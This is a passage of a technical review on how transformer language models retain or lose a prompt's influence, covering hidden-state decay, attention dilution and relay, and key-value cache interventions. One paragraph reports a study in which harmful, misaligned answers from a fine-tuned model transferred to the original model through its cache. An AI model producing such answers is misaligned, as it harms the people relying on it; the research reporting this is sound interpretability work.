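A small offset could still identify the prompt if it stood out clearly from everything else in the hidden state. Xiang therefore repeats the measurement with several continuations and computes a signal and a noise:

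$$S_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_c\,\Delta_{\ell,j}(t;c)\right)^2}{\sigma_{\ell,j}^2}, \qquad N_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\mathrm{Var}_c\, h_{\ell,j}(x \circ c, t)}{\sigma_{\ell,j}^2}.$$

The sums run over the $d$ numbers in the hidden state, and $\sigma_{\ell,j}$ puts them on the same scale. The signal is the part of the offset that stays the same whatever text follows. If the prompt raises one number by 0.2 after every continuation, the full effect counts, but if it raises the number after half the continuations and lowers it by the same amount after the other half, the effects cancel. The noise is how much hidden states vary between continuations.

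Xiang fits power laws to the signal, $S_\ell(t) \propto t^{-2\alpha}$, and the noise, $N_\ell(t) \propto t^{-2\beta}$. The exponents include a factor of 2 because the signal is a squared quantity, so the offset itself shrinks roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$. The noise hardly changed in nearly all the models ($\beta \approx 0$), so the decay exponent $\alpha$ measures how quickly the prompt's trace fades.

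The main experiments used 100 pairs of prompts of each of four kinds: a sentence and a copy with one word replaced, a sentence and its paraphrase, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences. Each pair had eight continuations, all passages from Wikipedia. The models came from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Pythia's developers released copies saved at many points in training, which let Xiang compare trained models with the same networks before training.

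| Model | Training | First layer | Intermediate layer | Last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Untrained | 0.73 | 0.41 (layer 6) | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m | Trained | 0.97 | 0.58 (layer 6) | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | Untrained | 0.73 | 0.38 (layer 8) | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b | Trained | 0.87 | 0.61 (layer 8) | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Untrained | 0.63 | 0.22 (layer 12) | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Trained | 0.74 | 0.55 (layer 12) | 0.58 |
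| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Trained | 0.95 | 0.63 (layer 7) | 0.55 |

Beyond the first few layers, the exponents were about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones, so training makes the trace fade faster. This is surprising if one expects training to teach a model to remember its instructions. From token 16 to token 1,024, $t$ grows 64-fold. Over that stretch, the offset shrinks by a factor of about 12 with an exponent of 0.6 ($64^{0.6} \approx 12$), but only about 4 with an exponent of 0.35, which is typical of the last layers of untrained Pythia. With an exponent of 1, it would shrink by a factor of 64.

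The size of the difference between the prompts had little effect on how fast the offset faded. In layer 11 of trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.69 for a single changed word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. Unrelated prompts produce a larger initial offset, but it shrinks in about the same proportion. Xiang had predicted that the kind of difference would not matter either. That was true of untrained Pythia, but in the trained model the offset between paraphrases faded more slowly, with an exponent of 0.59.

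The signal can fall because the offset shrinks or because its direction comes to depend more on the continuation. When Xiang squared the offsets before averaging, so that opposite directions no longer cancelled, the exponents in the deeper layers of trained Pythia-160m fell from 0.58–0.67 to 0.52–0.57. Most of the fading is therefore shrinkage, but a little of the prompt's effect survives in a form that varies with the later text, and a probe trained on other continuations could miss it.

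The power law is also only approximate. In the first layer of trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the exponent dropped to 0.24 over the last doubling of length, from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens. Xiang ruled out a statistical artefact and found that this layer's attention to the prompt rises and falls by about 30% around its general trend as distance grows. Extrapolating the curves to a conversation of 50,000 tokens would be risky.

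### Dilution and relay

The prompt stays in the key-value cache throughout these runs. Xiang attributes its fading to dilution, since attention weights sum to one and are shared among more tokens as the text grows. If a token spreads its attention evenly over everything before it, a prompt of $P$ tokens gets a share of $P/(P+t)$ after $t$ more tokens. For a 30-token prompt, that share is 65% at token 16 and 2.8% at token 1,024.

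The 23-fold drop in that example corresponds to an average exponent of about 0.75, close to the 0.73 measured in the first layer of untrained Pythia, where attention is nearly even. Dilution therefore explains almost all of the fading in that layer. It also explains why an exponent can be below 1 even when the share eventually falls as $1/t$.

Deeper layers have a second route, which Xiang calls relay. A token near the start of the continuation attends to the prompt and picks up some trace of it. In the next layer, a much later token can attend to that early token and pick up the trace from it. The number of tokens carrying a trace of the prompt keeps growing, even though the prompt itself occupies a fixed number of positions.

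Xiang describes this with a simplified model in which attention is perfectly even and layer $\ell$ multiplies whatever it passes on by a fixed gain $g_\ell$. Setting the difference between the two runs to 1 at every prompt position, the offset $\delta_\ell$ at continuation token $i$ is

$$\delta_\ell(i) = \delta_{\ell-1}(i) + \frac{g_\ell}{P+i}\left(P + \sum_{j=1}^{i} \delta_{\ell-1}(j)\right), \qquad \delta_0 = 0.$$

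In the brackets, $P$ stands for direct attention to the prompt and the sum for relay. The continuation tokens start out identical in both runs, so the sum is zero in the first layer, which leaves pure dilution, $\delta_1(i) = g_1 P/(P+i)$. Putting this into the equation for the second layer gives

$$\delta_2(i) \approx \frac{P}{P+i}\left[g_1 + g_2 + g_1 g_2 \ln\frac{P+i}{P}\right].$$

The logarithm comes from relay and grows with the length of the text, which partly makes up for dilution. With a 30-token prompt and the gains of 0.66 that Xiang estimated for untrained Pythia-1b, the offset falls about 12-fold between tokens 16 and 1,024 in the second layer, compared with 23-fold in the first. Each further layer can add another power of the logarithm, so the trace fades more slowly in deeper layers, as measured in untrained models. The fit was good for Pythia but not for the first layers of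 untrained Qwen.

Xiang also split the output of attention in Pythia-160m into the part that comes directly from the prompt and the part relayed by later tokens. Before training, the relayed part made up 73% to 97% of the squared offset at the end of the text in layers 2 to 11. It hardly faded, with an exponent between 0.01 and 0.18. After 512 training steps, or about a billion tokens, that exponent had risen to between 0.38 and 0.52, and the last layer's overall exponent had risen from 0.36 to 0.68.

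Xiang concludes that training suppresses relay, though "weakens" would be safer, because relay still made up more than half of the late offset in layers 2 to 11 at step 512. In the fully trained model, the direct and relayed parts partly cancel each other, and each fades more slowly than their sum. Xiang considers only the sum reliable at that stage, so it is hard to say how much relay contributes to the final exponents.

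The timing rules out attention sinks as the explanation for the faster fading. Many trained transformers give a large share of their attention to the first token regardless of its content, a pattern called an attention sink, which could draw attention away from the rest of the prompt. In Pythia-160m, however, the first token received at most 0.3% of attention in the layers measured until step 1,000, well after the faster fading had appeared. Once sinks form, attention weights become a poor guide to how much information a token receives, because much of the weight on the prompt goes to tokens that carry no specific information about it.

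### A limit that applies only to enormous texts

Dilution also underlies Xiang's theorem, whose name comes from the result in physics that a black hole retains only a few properties of the matter that formed it. For a transformer with $L$ layers and prompts of at most $P$ tokens, the offset after the last layer satisfies

$$\|\Delta_L(t)\| \le C\,\frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the model but not on $t$ or $P$. The division by $t$ comes from dilution, and the powers of the logarithm come from up to $L-1$ rounds of relay.

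The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that attention scores, which the model converts into weights, stay within fixed limits. This follows from the architecture, because each layer rescales hidden states to a standard length before computing queries and keys. The second is that hidden states don't come too close to zero before the rescaling, since dividing by a tiny length would magnify a tiny difference. Xiang found that this held on sample texts, though only narrowly in Qwen's first layer. The theorem doesn't cover models whose layers attend only to a sliding window, as most of Gemma 3's do.

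For a trained model, the limit is far too loose to be useful at any length Xiang measured. The proof must cover the case where the prompt tokens get the highest attention scores and all others the lowest. If the two scores differ by $D$, each prompt token can get $e^D$ times the weight of any other token, and the best general limit on the prompt's share of attention is about $P e^D/t$. In untrained Pythia-160m, $D$ was typically about 2, so $e^D$ was small. After training, the median $D$ was 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3 and even higher in the deep layers. A $D$ of 17 already makes $e^D$ more than ten million, so for a 26-token prompt, this limit stays above 100% until the text is hundreds of millions of tokens long. The exponents measured in trained models therefore neither confirm nor contradict the theorem, as Xiang acknowledges.

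### Cancelling the dilution

Xiang tested the explanation by intervening in attention. When a later token attends to the prompt, the intervention adds

$$\gamma \ln\frac{P+t}{P}$$

to the attention scores of the prompt tokens. (Xiang leaves out the first token, and writes the formula with absolute positions.) The model exponentiates scores to get weights, so with $\gamma = 1$ this multiplies the weight of each prompt token by $(P+t)/P$, which is exactly the factor that dilution removes. With even attention and a 30-token prompt, the prompt's share then falls only from 74% at token 16 to 51% at token 1,024.

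In the last layer measured, this cut the exponent from 0.35 to 0.06 in untrained Pythia-160m and from 0.65 to 0.25 in the trained model. Xiang then adjusted the strength separately for each attention head, which brought the trained model's exponent to about zero in that layer and below zero in earlier layers, meaning that the offset grew in those earlier layers.

The boost raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Applying the same boost to every head raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 16.1% at full strength and 2.6% at half strength. Adjusting each head separately raised it by at least 140%, so that version of the network hardly worked as a language model.

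Xiang ran a placebo test, giving the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. At full strength, the placebo lowered the exponent in the last layer from 0.65 to 0.53 and raised perplexity by 10.3%. At half strength, the prompt boost had lowered the exponent further, to 0.48, while raising perplexity by only 2.6%. Attention to the prompt therefore matters more than a general disturbance of the model. But in layer 6 the placebo lowered the exponent considerably, from 0.56 to 0.34. Xiang attributes this to the first tokens of the continuation already carrying relayed traces of the prompt.

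For untrained models, this is strong evidence that dilution causes the fading, since cancelling exactly the predicted factor nearly stops it. The evidence is weaker for trained models, because a large enough boost to the prompt could preserve the offset whatever made it fade. One possible cause is a learned preference for recent tokens, which Xiang found developing in the first layer later in training. Cancelling only the predicted factor still left exponents of 0.11 to 0.29 in the trained model, so something besides uniform dilution may contribute, although Xiang argues that no second mechanism is needed.

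### What survives in the text itself

A shared continuation deliberately prevents the prompt from persisting through what the model writes. To study that route, Xiang let models write freely and trained a classifier to tell from the words alone which of two prompts preceded the text. The classifier saw only a short window of text, 32 tokens for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 8 for Pythia-160m, without word order.

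At token 512, it could still identify the language of the prompt, with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia, compared with 50% for guessing. It could not identify a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. The test was small, with three scenes and 32 texts for each prompt, and a count of 32 words might well miss a difference in genre that a reader would notice.

When both prompts were followed by the same continuation, the hidden-state trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as other traces. A French prompt therefore seems to keep the model writing in French mainly because the first words come out in French and each later word follows French text. Even so, between 4 and 11 of the 32 texts in each of Qwen's scenes switched language.

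In an ordinary conversation, a model can keep behaving as its prompt requires even when the prompt has little direct effect on the current hidden state. An observer cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the model is using a stored instruction or imitating its own earlier words.

### A faded trace or lost access

Xiang writes that "the prompt is forgotten" once the generated text is taken into account. In everyday use, forgetting something means being unable to recall it when needed. Xiang's measurements of the offset don't test that, because the continuations never required the model to recall the prompt.

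One of Xiang's hand-written prompts is about an old fisherman who pulls his red boat onto a beach, and in another version the boat is blue. Each prompt is followed by a thousand or more tokens of Wikipedia. The boat's colour doesn't help predict an encyclopaedia article, so a good model should give it little weight. Consistent with this, perplexity rose when Xiang boosted attention to the prompt. In a preliminary run with the boost at full strength, it rose 14.0% on human-written text but only 8.3% on text the model had written from the prompt, where the prompt was presumably more relevant.

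When Xiang put the continuation's sentences in random order, the traces faded more slowly in the deep layers of trained models. The exponent for a one-word change fell from 0.69 to 0.61 in Pythia-160m and from 0.60 to 0.48 in Pythia-1b, but did not change in untrained models. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives these layers relevant recent material, which displaces the prompt, but did not test this explanation.

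If the difference between two runs vanished from the whole state of an LSTM like those Chien and colleagues studied, we could conclude that the model had forgotten it. An LSTM has access to earlier words only through its state, so two runs with identical states must behave identically from then on. In a transformer, the prompt's cache entries still differ between the two runs even when the difference at the current token is close to zero, so the information could be in something like activity-silent storage until a later token retrieves it.

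Dilution alone wouldn't prevent a later token from retrieving the fisherman's boat. Suppose a question arrives after 1,024 tokens and one attention head gives a single prompt token a score 10 points higher than all the others. That token gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight of each of the roughly 1,050 others, and so about 95% of the head's attention. Score differences of 17 or more between the highest and lowest tokens are normal in trained Pythia-160m, though this doesn't show that any head picks out the boat. The wide range of scores that makes Xiang's theorem uninformative at these lengths would also make precise retrieval possible.

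The theorem covers every possible continuation, including one that ends by asking what colour the boat was. It therefore implies that even attention focused as well as possible on the relevant tokens must eventually fail, but only for texts of hundreds of millions of tokens or more. The measurements used texts of realistic length, none of which contained questions.

Some indirect evidence suggests that models can use distant text when it is relevant. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured how much better a model predicts a passage when it can see further back, and subtracted the improvement that the same words gave in scrambled order. With Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, ordered text nearly 1,000 tokens back still improved prediction in all ten collections of writing and speech. The benefit per token was roughly inversely proportional to distance,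 but the stretch from 100 to 1,000 tokens contributed about as much in total as the stretch from 10 to 100 because it contains ten times as many tokens.

Barenholtz presents this as a law about language, and explicitly not as a claim about any internal state. But the models must have had some access to distant text, since it improved their predictions. The law also suggests that some fading is appropriate, because words further back usually have less bearing on the next one. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) reports that LSTMs predicted text better when the researchers made the models' memory fade as a power law, to match the statistics of language.

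Xiang's own tests of instructions come closer to showing recovery. When Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was told to answer only in French and then wrote 2,048 tokens, only 31% of its outputs were entirely in French. A half-strength boost to the instruction raised this to 94%. Boosting raised the 1.5-billion-parameter version's figure from 84% to between 94% and 100%, and a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text but had the same average strength. The boost adds no information about French and only changes how strongly later tokens draw on the existing keys and values, so those entries must have remained usable.

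But the boost was active throughout each output, so it may have prevented the first slip into another language instead of restoring an instruction that had lost its effect. Oddly, with the larger model, it also raised the share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction itself from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The boost also seemed to help in a test with eight-turn conversations, but with 32 conversations per condition, the improvement could have been chance.

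A direct test would combine the two kinds of measurement by placing the red-boat and blue-boat prompts before the same thousand tokens, recording the offset as it faded, and then asking for the boat's colour in both runs. If the model answered correctly and the offset jumped back up at the question, that would suggest the trace had faded because the model wasn't using the information, not because it had lost it. If the offset stayed small and the answers were guesses, the model would have forgotten the colour. The test would need models that can answer such questions reliably over short distances, which may exclude Pythia-160m. Even a correct answer would leave open whether the colour came from the prompt's own cache entries or from traces relayed by later tokens. Separating these requires changing or removing particular cache entries and seeing whether the answer changes.

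## Testing what later tokens draw from the key-value cache

Every transformer depends on its cache, since only attention moves information between positions. A model that lost its whole cache in the middle of a story about a red boat could use only the latest token. It would continue the story poorly whether or not it had stored anything about the boat, so researchers test for stored information by changing a particular part of the cache and leaving the rest as it was.

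| Intervention | What changes | What stays fixed | What a change in the output shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking attention | Chosen later tokens can't read chosen earlier ones, in chosen layers | Earlier text, weights, all other attention links | The model normally gets something it needs by this route, or the loss upset its attention |
| Removing entries | No later token can read the removed entries | Earlier text, weights, remaining entries | Later tokens needed something in those entries, or the loss upset their attention |
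| Swapping entries | Some keys or values come from another run | Earlier text, weights, all other entries | The difference between the two runs' entries affects the output |
| Editing entries once | The researcher adds a vector to some keys or values | Earlier text, weights, all other entries | Stored entries can steer later output, whether or not the model normally uses them that way |

In each case the researcher measures the probabilities of particular tokens, or checks the finished answer.

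### Blocking attention

Blocking works on the attention scores, before the model converts them to weights. Let $T$ be the later tokens that should lose access and $S$ the earlier positions they should not read. In each chosen layer and head, the score that token $i$ gives position $j$ becomes

$$\tilde s_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } i \in T \text{ and } j \in S,\\ s_{ij} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

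which gives the blocked positions a weight of exactly zero. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) credits the method to Geva and colleagues, who used it in 2023 to find the layers at which facts reach the position where a model makes its prediction.

Blocking attention can separate the two routes by which the boat's colour might reach a question a thousand tokens later. Stopping the question from attending to the prompt would close the direct route, while stopping the text in between from attending to the prompt would close the indirect route through that text. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in models that take audio input, where information can go straight from the recording to the answer or pass through the written prompt first. Its tests mainly use examples that the model reliably answers correctly, because blocking would not lower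 accuracy if the model were already guessing.

If blocking has no effect, the model may not need the information, it may have another route to it, or attention may have already copied it to the later tokens in an earlier layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes an example of this last case. The researchers took a phrase that makes a model switch language and disabled its cache entries one layer at a time. They found that access mattered most at layers 0 and 17. Once attention had written the trigger's effect into the final token's residual stream, blocking the cache entries no longer prevented the switch.

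Percentage changes in log probability are also hard to compare across models. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports the change in the average log probability of the right answer as a percentage of its starting value. A drop of 0.1 is therefore a 100% change for a model that starts at −0.1 and a 10% change for one that starts at −1.

A more basic problem is that blocking does more than withhold information. Attention weights must sum to one, so the weight that the blocked positions lose goes to the others. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the exact size of the effect. Suppose an entry has weight $p$ and value $v$, and the attention output is $a$. Without the entry, the output is $(a - pv)/(1-p)$, which is a change of

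$$\Delta = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(a - v).$$

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the first token, and that token's value is zero. The token contributes nothing to the head's output, but removing it makes the output 2.5 times as large ($1/0.4$). This may disrupt the rest of the model, even though removing the token loses no information. If an entry's value equals the head's output, $a$, removing it has no effect on that head, however much attention it gets.

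Researchers therefore block other attention links as a control. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how models choose between options that have names and descriptions, blocks ten kinds of attention link in the same four-layer windows and compares the effects. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks attention between an item and its matching cultural identity, then between the same item and one that doesn't match. Such controls are most convincing when the links they block normally carry about as much attention as the links being tested.

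### Models that work with part of their cache

Much of the evidence on removing entries comes from engineers trying to save memory. Zhang and colleagues put the cache of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, at about 48 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, compared with about 7 gigabytes for its weights. Eviction methods shrink the cache by deleting the entries that seem least useful. If the model then does a task as well as before, it did not need those entries for the rest of the task.

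Park, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *KEYDIFF*, had two Llama models read long documents in blocks of 128 tokens. After each block, they kept the entries whose keys were least like the average key, up to a fixed limit. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, this removed 23% of the cache on average and lowered scores on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, by no more than 0.04%. With a limit of about 6,000, it removed 33% and lowered scores by 1.5%. But 49% of LongBench prompts fit within the higher limit and lost nothing while the model read them, so the average understates the effect on longer prompts.

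A model can also do without an entry because of relay, if later tokens picked up its content before its removal. Gould and van den Hengel (2026), in *Back from the Future*, built an eviction method on this kind of redundancy. They give token $x_i$ the score

$$s_i = 1 - P(x_i \mid x_{i+1}, \ldots, x_t)$$

and remove the tokens with the lowest scores, which are the ones that later text predicts best. (Language models learn to predict forwards, so they approximate the probability by reversing the causal mask.) Successful eviction therefore shows that the remaining cache was sufficient, but not that the model had no use for what the removed tokens said.

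It also depends on the task. Gould and van den Hengel warn that methods based on attention may delete a fact that the text mentions only once, because it attracts little attention until a question requires it. Without the entries for "red", a model might summarize the fisherman's story just as well, but it could not answer a question about the boat. "Needle in a haystack" tests check for this by hiding one fact in a long unrelated text. With a limit of about 6,000 tokens, Park and colleagues' method recalled the fact about as often as three rival methods in short documents and more often in long ones.

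### How much of an effect a swap restores

Swapping avoids the worst problem with removal, because every position keeps an entry from a real run. The run that supplies the entries is the donor and the run that receives them is the recipient. If $m$ is some measure of the output, such as the difference between two tokens' log probabilities, the share of the effect that the swap restores is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{swap}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}.$$

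A share of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means the recipient behaves like the donor. The share can be negative or greater than 1. The shares of different parts of the cache need not add up to 1, since the parts can interact or hold the same information.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's answer to one question affects its next answer. To measure the share of the difference that an intervention reproduces across many pairs of runs, it uses the slope of a line through the origin, $R = \sum_k x_k y_k / \sum_k x_k^2$, where $x_k$ is the full difference for pair $k$ and $y_k$ is the part that the intervention reproduces. The researchers replaced the hidden state at the first answer from a given layer upwards. $R$ was 1 when the replacement started at the embedding and fell when it started at later layers, because later tokens had already read the answer from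 the layers below.

The cleanest design compares two runs with the same visible tokens but different caches. The current token starts from the same embedding in both, so any later difference between the runs must come from the cache. Since the text and weights normally determine the cache, the researcher has to intervene to make the caches differ.

### An edit that outlasts an unchanged digit

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, used this design to study how Qwen3-4B chooses a number. The model answered 17 to the prompt "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." They then reran the prompt, changing only the activation of one neuron in layer 29 at the last token before the answer, from −9.86 to −8.04. This time the model answered 15.

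Both answers begin with the token "1". Huang and Liu switched off the edit before the model processed that token, so the two runs had the same text and the same computation from then on. The edit came after the attention step of layer 29, so it could change the keys and values only at the edited position in layers 30 to 35, the last six. Saved copies of the cache confirmed this.

They measured the model's preference after the "1" as

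$$m = \ln P(7) - \ln P(5).$$

The margin was +0.390 without the edit and −0.030 with it. The key-value cache entries at the edited position were then swapped between the runs, and the model was left to finish the number.

| Recipient | Entries from the other run | Margin | Share | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | None | +0.390 | – | 17 |
| Unedited | Layers 32–33 | +0.104 | 68% | 17 |
| Unedited | Layers 30–35 | −0.030 | 100% | 15 |
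| Edited | None | −0.030 | – | 15 |
| Edited | Layers 32–33 | +0.257 | 68% | 17 |
| Edited | Layers 30–35 | +0.390 | 100% | 17 |

For the first swap, $R = (0.104 - 0.390)/(-0.030 - 0.390) = 0.68$. Swapping all six layers necessarily restored the whole effect, because the caches differed nowhere else. Swapping a run's entries with its own, or the unchanged entries one position earlier, had no effect. These three swaps are mainly checks that the software works. The partial swaps are more informative, and layers 32 and 33 accounted for the largest share of the effect among the three pairs of layers that Huang and Liu tested.

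The table also shows why counting changed answers is risky. Swapping layers 32 and 33 moved the margin by almost the same amount in both directions, but only the swap into the edited run changed the answer, because that run was 0.03 from a tie while the unedited run was 0.39 away.

Huang and Liu next swapped the keys and values of layers 32 and 33 separately. Swapping only the values gave a share of about 54%, and swapping only the keys gave about 14%. Most of the effect therefore came from what the position passed on, not from how much attention it got. The two shares add up to the joint figure of 68%, which suggests little interaction between keys and values. Huang and Liu had decided in advance to call the values dominant only if they reached 80% of the joint effect, and in at least one direction they fell just short. The division between content and attention is also inexact, because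 changing a value in layer 32 alters the queries in layer 33.

To see how the model used the values, Huang and Liu copied attention outputs in layer 33 from a run with swapped values into the edited run. Copying head 26's output moved the margin by 0.153, or 36% of the original effect, while copying the outputs of the other 31 heads together moved it by 0.034. Yet their immediate contributions to the margin were nearly equal, at about 0.022 for head 26 and 0.023 for the others. The difference arose in later layers, and it shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025 when Huang and Liu held the outputs of the last two MLPs fixed. A swap's share of the original effect therefore depends partly on how later layers respond to what the model reads, not only on how much is stored.

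The study's weakness is that the figures of 68%, 54% and 14% come from one prompt and one model. Huang and Liu chose the prompt because the edit changed its answer, which happened with only one of 18 prompts. Its log odds between 17 and 15 were 0.39 from a tie, while the median distance across the 18 was about 20. The edit shifted the odds from 17 towards 15 in all 18 prompts, and an edit of matched size to another neuron in the same layer shifted them slightly the other way. On one further prompt, a slightly stronger edit lowered the margin between 7 and 5 from 10.93 to 10.57, but the model still answered 17. Of twelve new wordings, only one met the conditions for a follow-up test, and its answer also stayed at 17.

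Even so, one clear case is enough to show that a transformer can carry information past a token that doesn't reveal it, and that this information can change what the model writes next. Because the researchers introduced the difference themselves, the case doesn't show that the model does this unprompted.

### Swapping what the model stored by itself

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) used content that the models had computed themselves. They gave two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", followed by a row of dots and the word "Answer:". Although the dots add no information, 100 to 500 of these filler tokens raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on such questions from 54% to about 72%.

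The researchers then took 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied only the cache entries of 100 dots from one run (the donor) to the other (the recipient). The visible dots were the same in both. After the swap, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The recipient's own question was still in its cache, which may be why the model rarely gave the donor's answer.

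A second test used systems of equations, so the model had to work out the stored number instead of recalling it. The swap raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. It changed 35% of answers, but only 6% of all answers became the donor's, so most of the changes were damage rather than a transfer of the donor's answer. A third task required adding two numerical facts. Swapping only the dots where one of the two numbers was decodable produced most of the effect, and swapping the other dots produced almost none. This difference is hard to explain as general damage. It is good evidence that the model kept particular intermediate results in the cache without writing them down, and used them.

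Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, made the caches differ by changing the model instead of the text. They fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, such as always answering in German, and swapped caches in both directions between each fine-tuned model and its original. If the original model answers in German when given the fine-tuned model's cache, that cache is sufficient for the behaviour. If the fine-tuned model stops answering in German when given the original's cache, it was relying on its own cache for the behaviour.

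Both were true for responding in German, refusing and most other habits of response. Tendencies such as giving harmful advice also largely transferred. In one test, 7.2% of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model's answers were misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers with its own cache, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it read the fine-tuned model's cache. Skills such as extracting data into a set format mostly did not transfer, so they must depend on the weights the model uses while writing. Much of the effect on habits and tendencies came from a few positions, especially the last token of the prompt and formatting tokens, which were the same in every training example.

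### Editing the cache once

An edit can also test how long a stored difference keeps its influence. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, wanted small models to reason step by step. They built pairs of prompts whose worked examples either included the reasoning or gave only the answer, and averaged the difference between the keys and values at the final token. After a model had read a new question, they added this difference to the stored entries of one token, in every layer:

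$$K^{*} = K + c_k S_k, \qquad V^{*} = V + c_v S_v.$$

Here $S_k$ and $S_v$ are the average differences, and $c_k$ and $c_v$ set the strength of the edit. The model then wrote its answer without further edits. Steering through hidden states usually requires adding a vector at every generation step, whereas an edited cache entry stays in place.

After the edit, all six small models wrote longer answers, with Llama-3.1-8B's average length rising from 156 tokens to 297. With greedy decoding, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, rose by 0.9 to 5 percentage points in all six. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose by less than one point in four models and fell in the other two. The edit thus had a larger and more reliable effect on how the models wrote than on their accuracy. In a 20-question test of the smallest model, edits for different styles of reasoning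 produced numbered steps in 95% of answers and analogies in 90%, but a less common bracketed format in 15%.

Large edits can put the model into states that it would never reach by itself. In one set of tests by Belitsky and colleagues, edits to the values worked best at a strength of about 6, or six times the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. Success at that strength shows that stored values can control the output, but not that they normally do. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), researchers replaced what 250 attention heads read from the task description with entries from another run. The model's next step followed the other run about 77% of the time with the values at normal size, 93% with them doubled and 97% with them quadrupled. The result at normal size is the better guide to ordinary behaviour.

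Pustovit found that editing values in only the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing them in every layer, but that edits that were too strong made the text incoherent. When he joined unaltered caches that had been computed separately, without correcting their positions, accuracy on questions that needed several facts fell from 84% to 78%. Loos and Eberle also checked for damage to the output and found that, in one task, between 17% and 41% of answers collapsed into repetition when the fine-tuned model used only the original model's cache.

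Swapping only some directions within a hidden state can also mislead by making a model appear to use information that it doesn't, according to work by Makelov and colleagues cited in *DecodeShare* (2026). One safeguard is to repeat the swap with an unrelated donor. *SCIT* (2026), which studies models that reason partly in hidden vectors instead of words, reports that randomly chosen donors also scored highly in one test, so it does not treat that test as clean evidence about what the cache means.

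The results of Belitsky and colleagues don't show whether the edited cache entry kept steering the model through a 300-token answer or mattered only for the opening words. In their examples, every answer in the analogical style begins with "Just like", and a model that has written those words is likely to continue with an analogy whatever its cache contains. Xiang's models similarly seemed to keep writing French once they had started. One could test this by restoring the original entry after the first few words, or by making the edited and unedited models continue from the same opening. Huang and Liu's experiment has that control, but only over a single digit.

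## Content kept active while the model writes other text

In many tests of human working memory, volunteers have to remember something while they do another task. The nearest equivalent for a language model is keeping something in mind while writing unrelated text. Cache swaps show that a model can store results it has not written down, but they don't show whether those results also appear in the hidden states of the tokens in between.

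Each new token starts from its own embedding, so an idea that is active at ten tokens in a row must be fetched from the cache or recomputed at each one. The model could instead leave the idea in the cache until it is needed, as in activity-silent storage. The text might be identical in both cases, so researchers have to examine the hidden states at the tokens before the idea is used.

### Preparing for later tokens

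*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu et al., 2024) describes two reasons why information about a later word can be active early, called pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes information because later tokens will need it, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and that information happens to be useful later as well. For example, a model reading about a fisherman and his boat may represent the seaside because that helps it predict the word "beach", and the seaside will probably still be relevant ten words later.

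To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed how models learn. Training adjusts a network to reduce its total prediction error over all positions. If $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the error at position $j$, a hidden state $h_i$ affects the total through

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial h_i} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_j}{\partial h_i}.$$

The first term concerns the next token, and the sum concerns later tokens, which read position $i$ through attention. Only the sum could teach a model to pre-cache, and myopic training leaves it out. A myopic model can still attend to earlier tokens, but its training never rewards one position for preparing something for a later one. If it predicts text nearly as well as a normally trained model, pre-caching can't matter much.

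Wu and colleagues devised an artificial task that a model can solve only by pre-caching, which means computing information that doesn't help predict the next token but will help predict later ones. They found much less pre-caching in small models of ordinary text, such as GPT-2. This suggests that those models rely mostly on breadcrumbs, which are information computed to predict the next token that also helps predict later ones. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, where it was no longer negligible.

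*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The researchers scored features of Gemma 2 for pre-caching, then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single hidden state. The maps relied less on the features with high pre-caching scores. However, a feature can be useful at later tokens without indicating which words they are. For example, a running count of the characters in a line helps the model predict a later line break, but gives almost no information about the word five tokens ahead. The result is therefore better evidence about why future words are predictable than about how much pre-caching models do.

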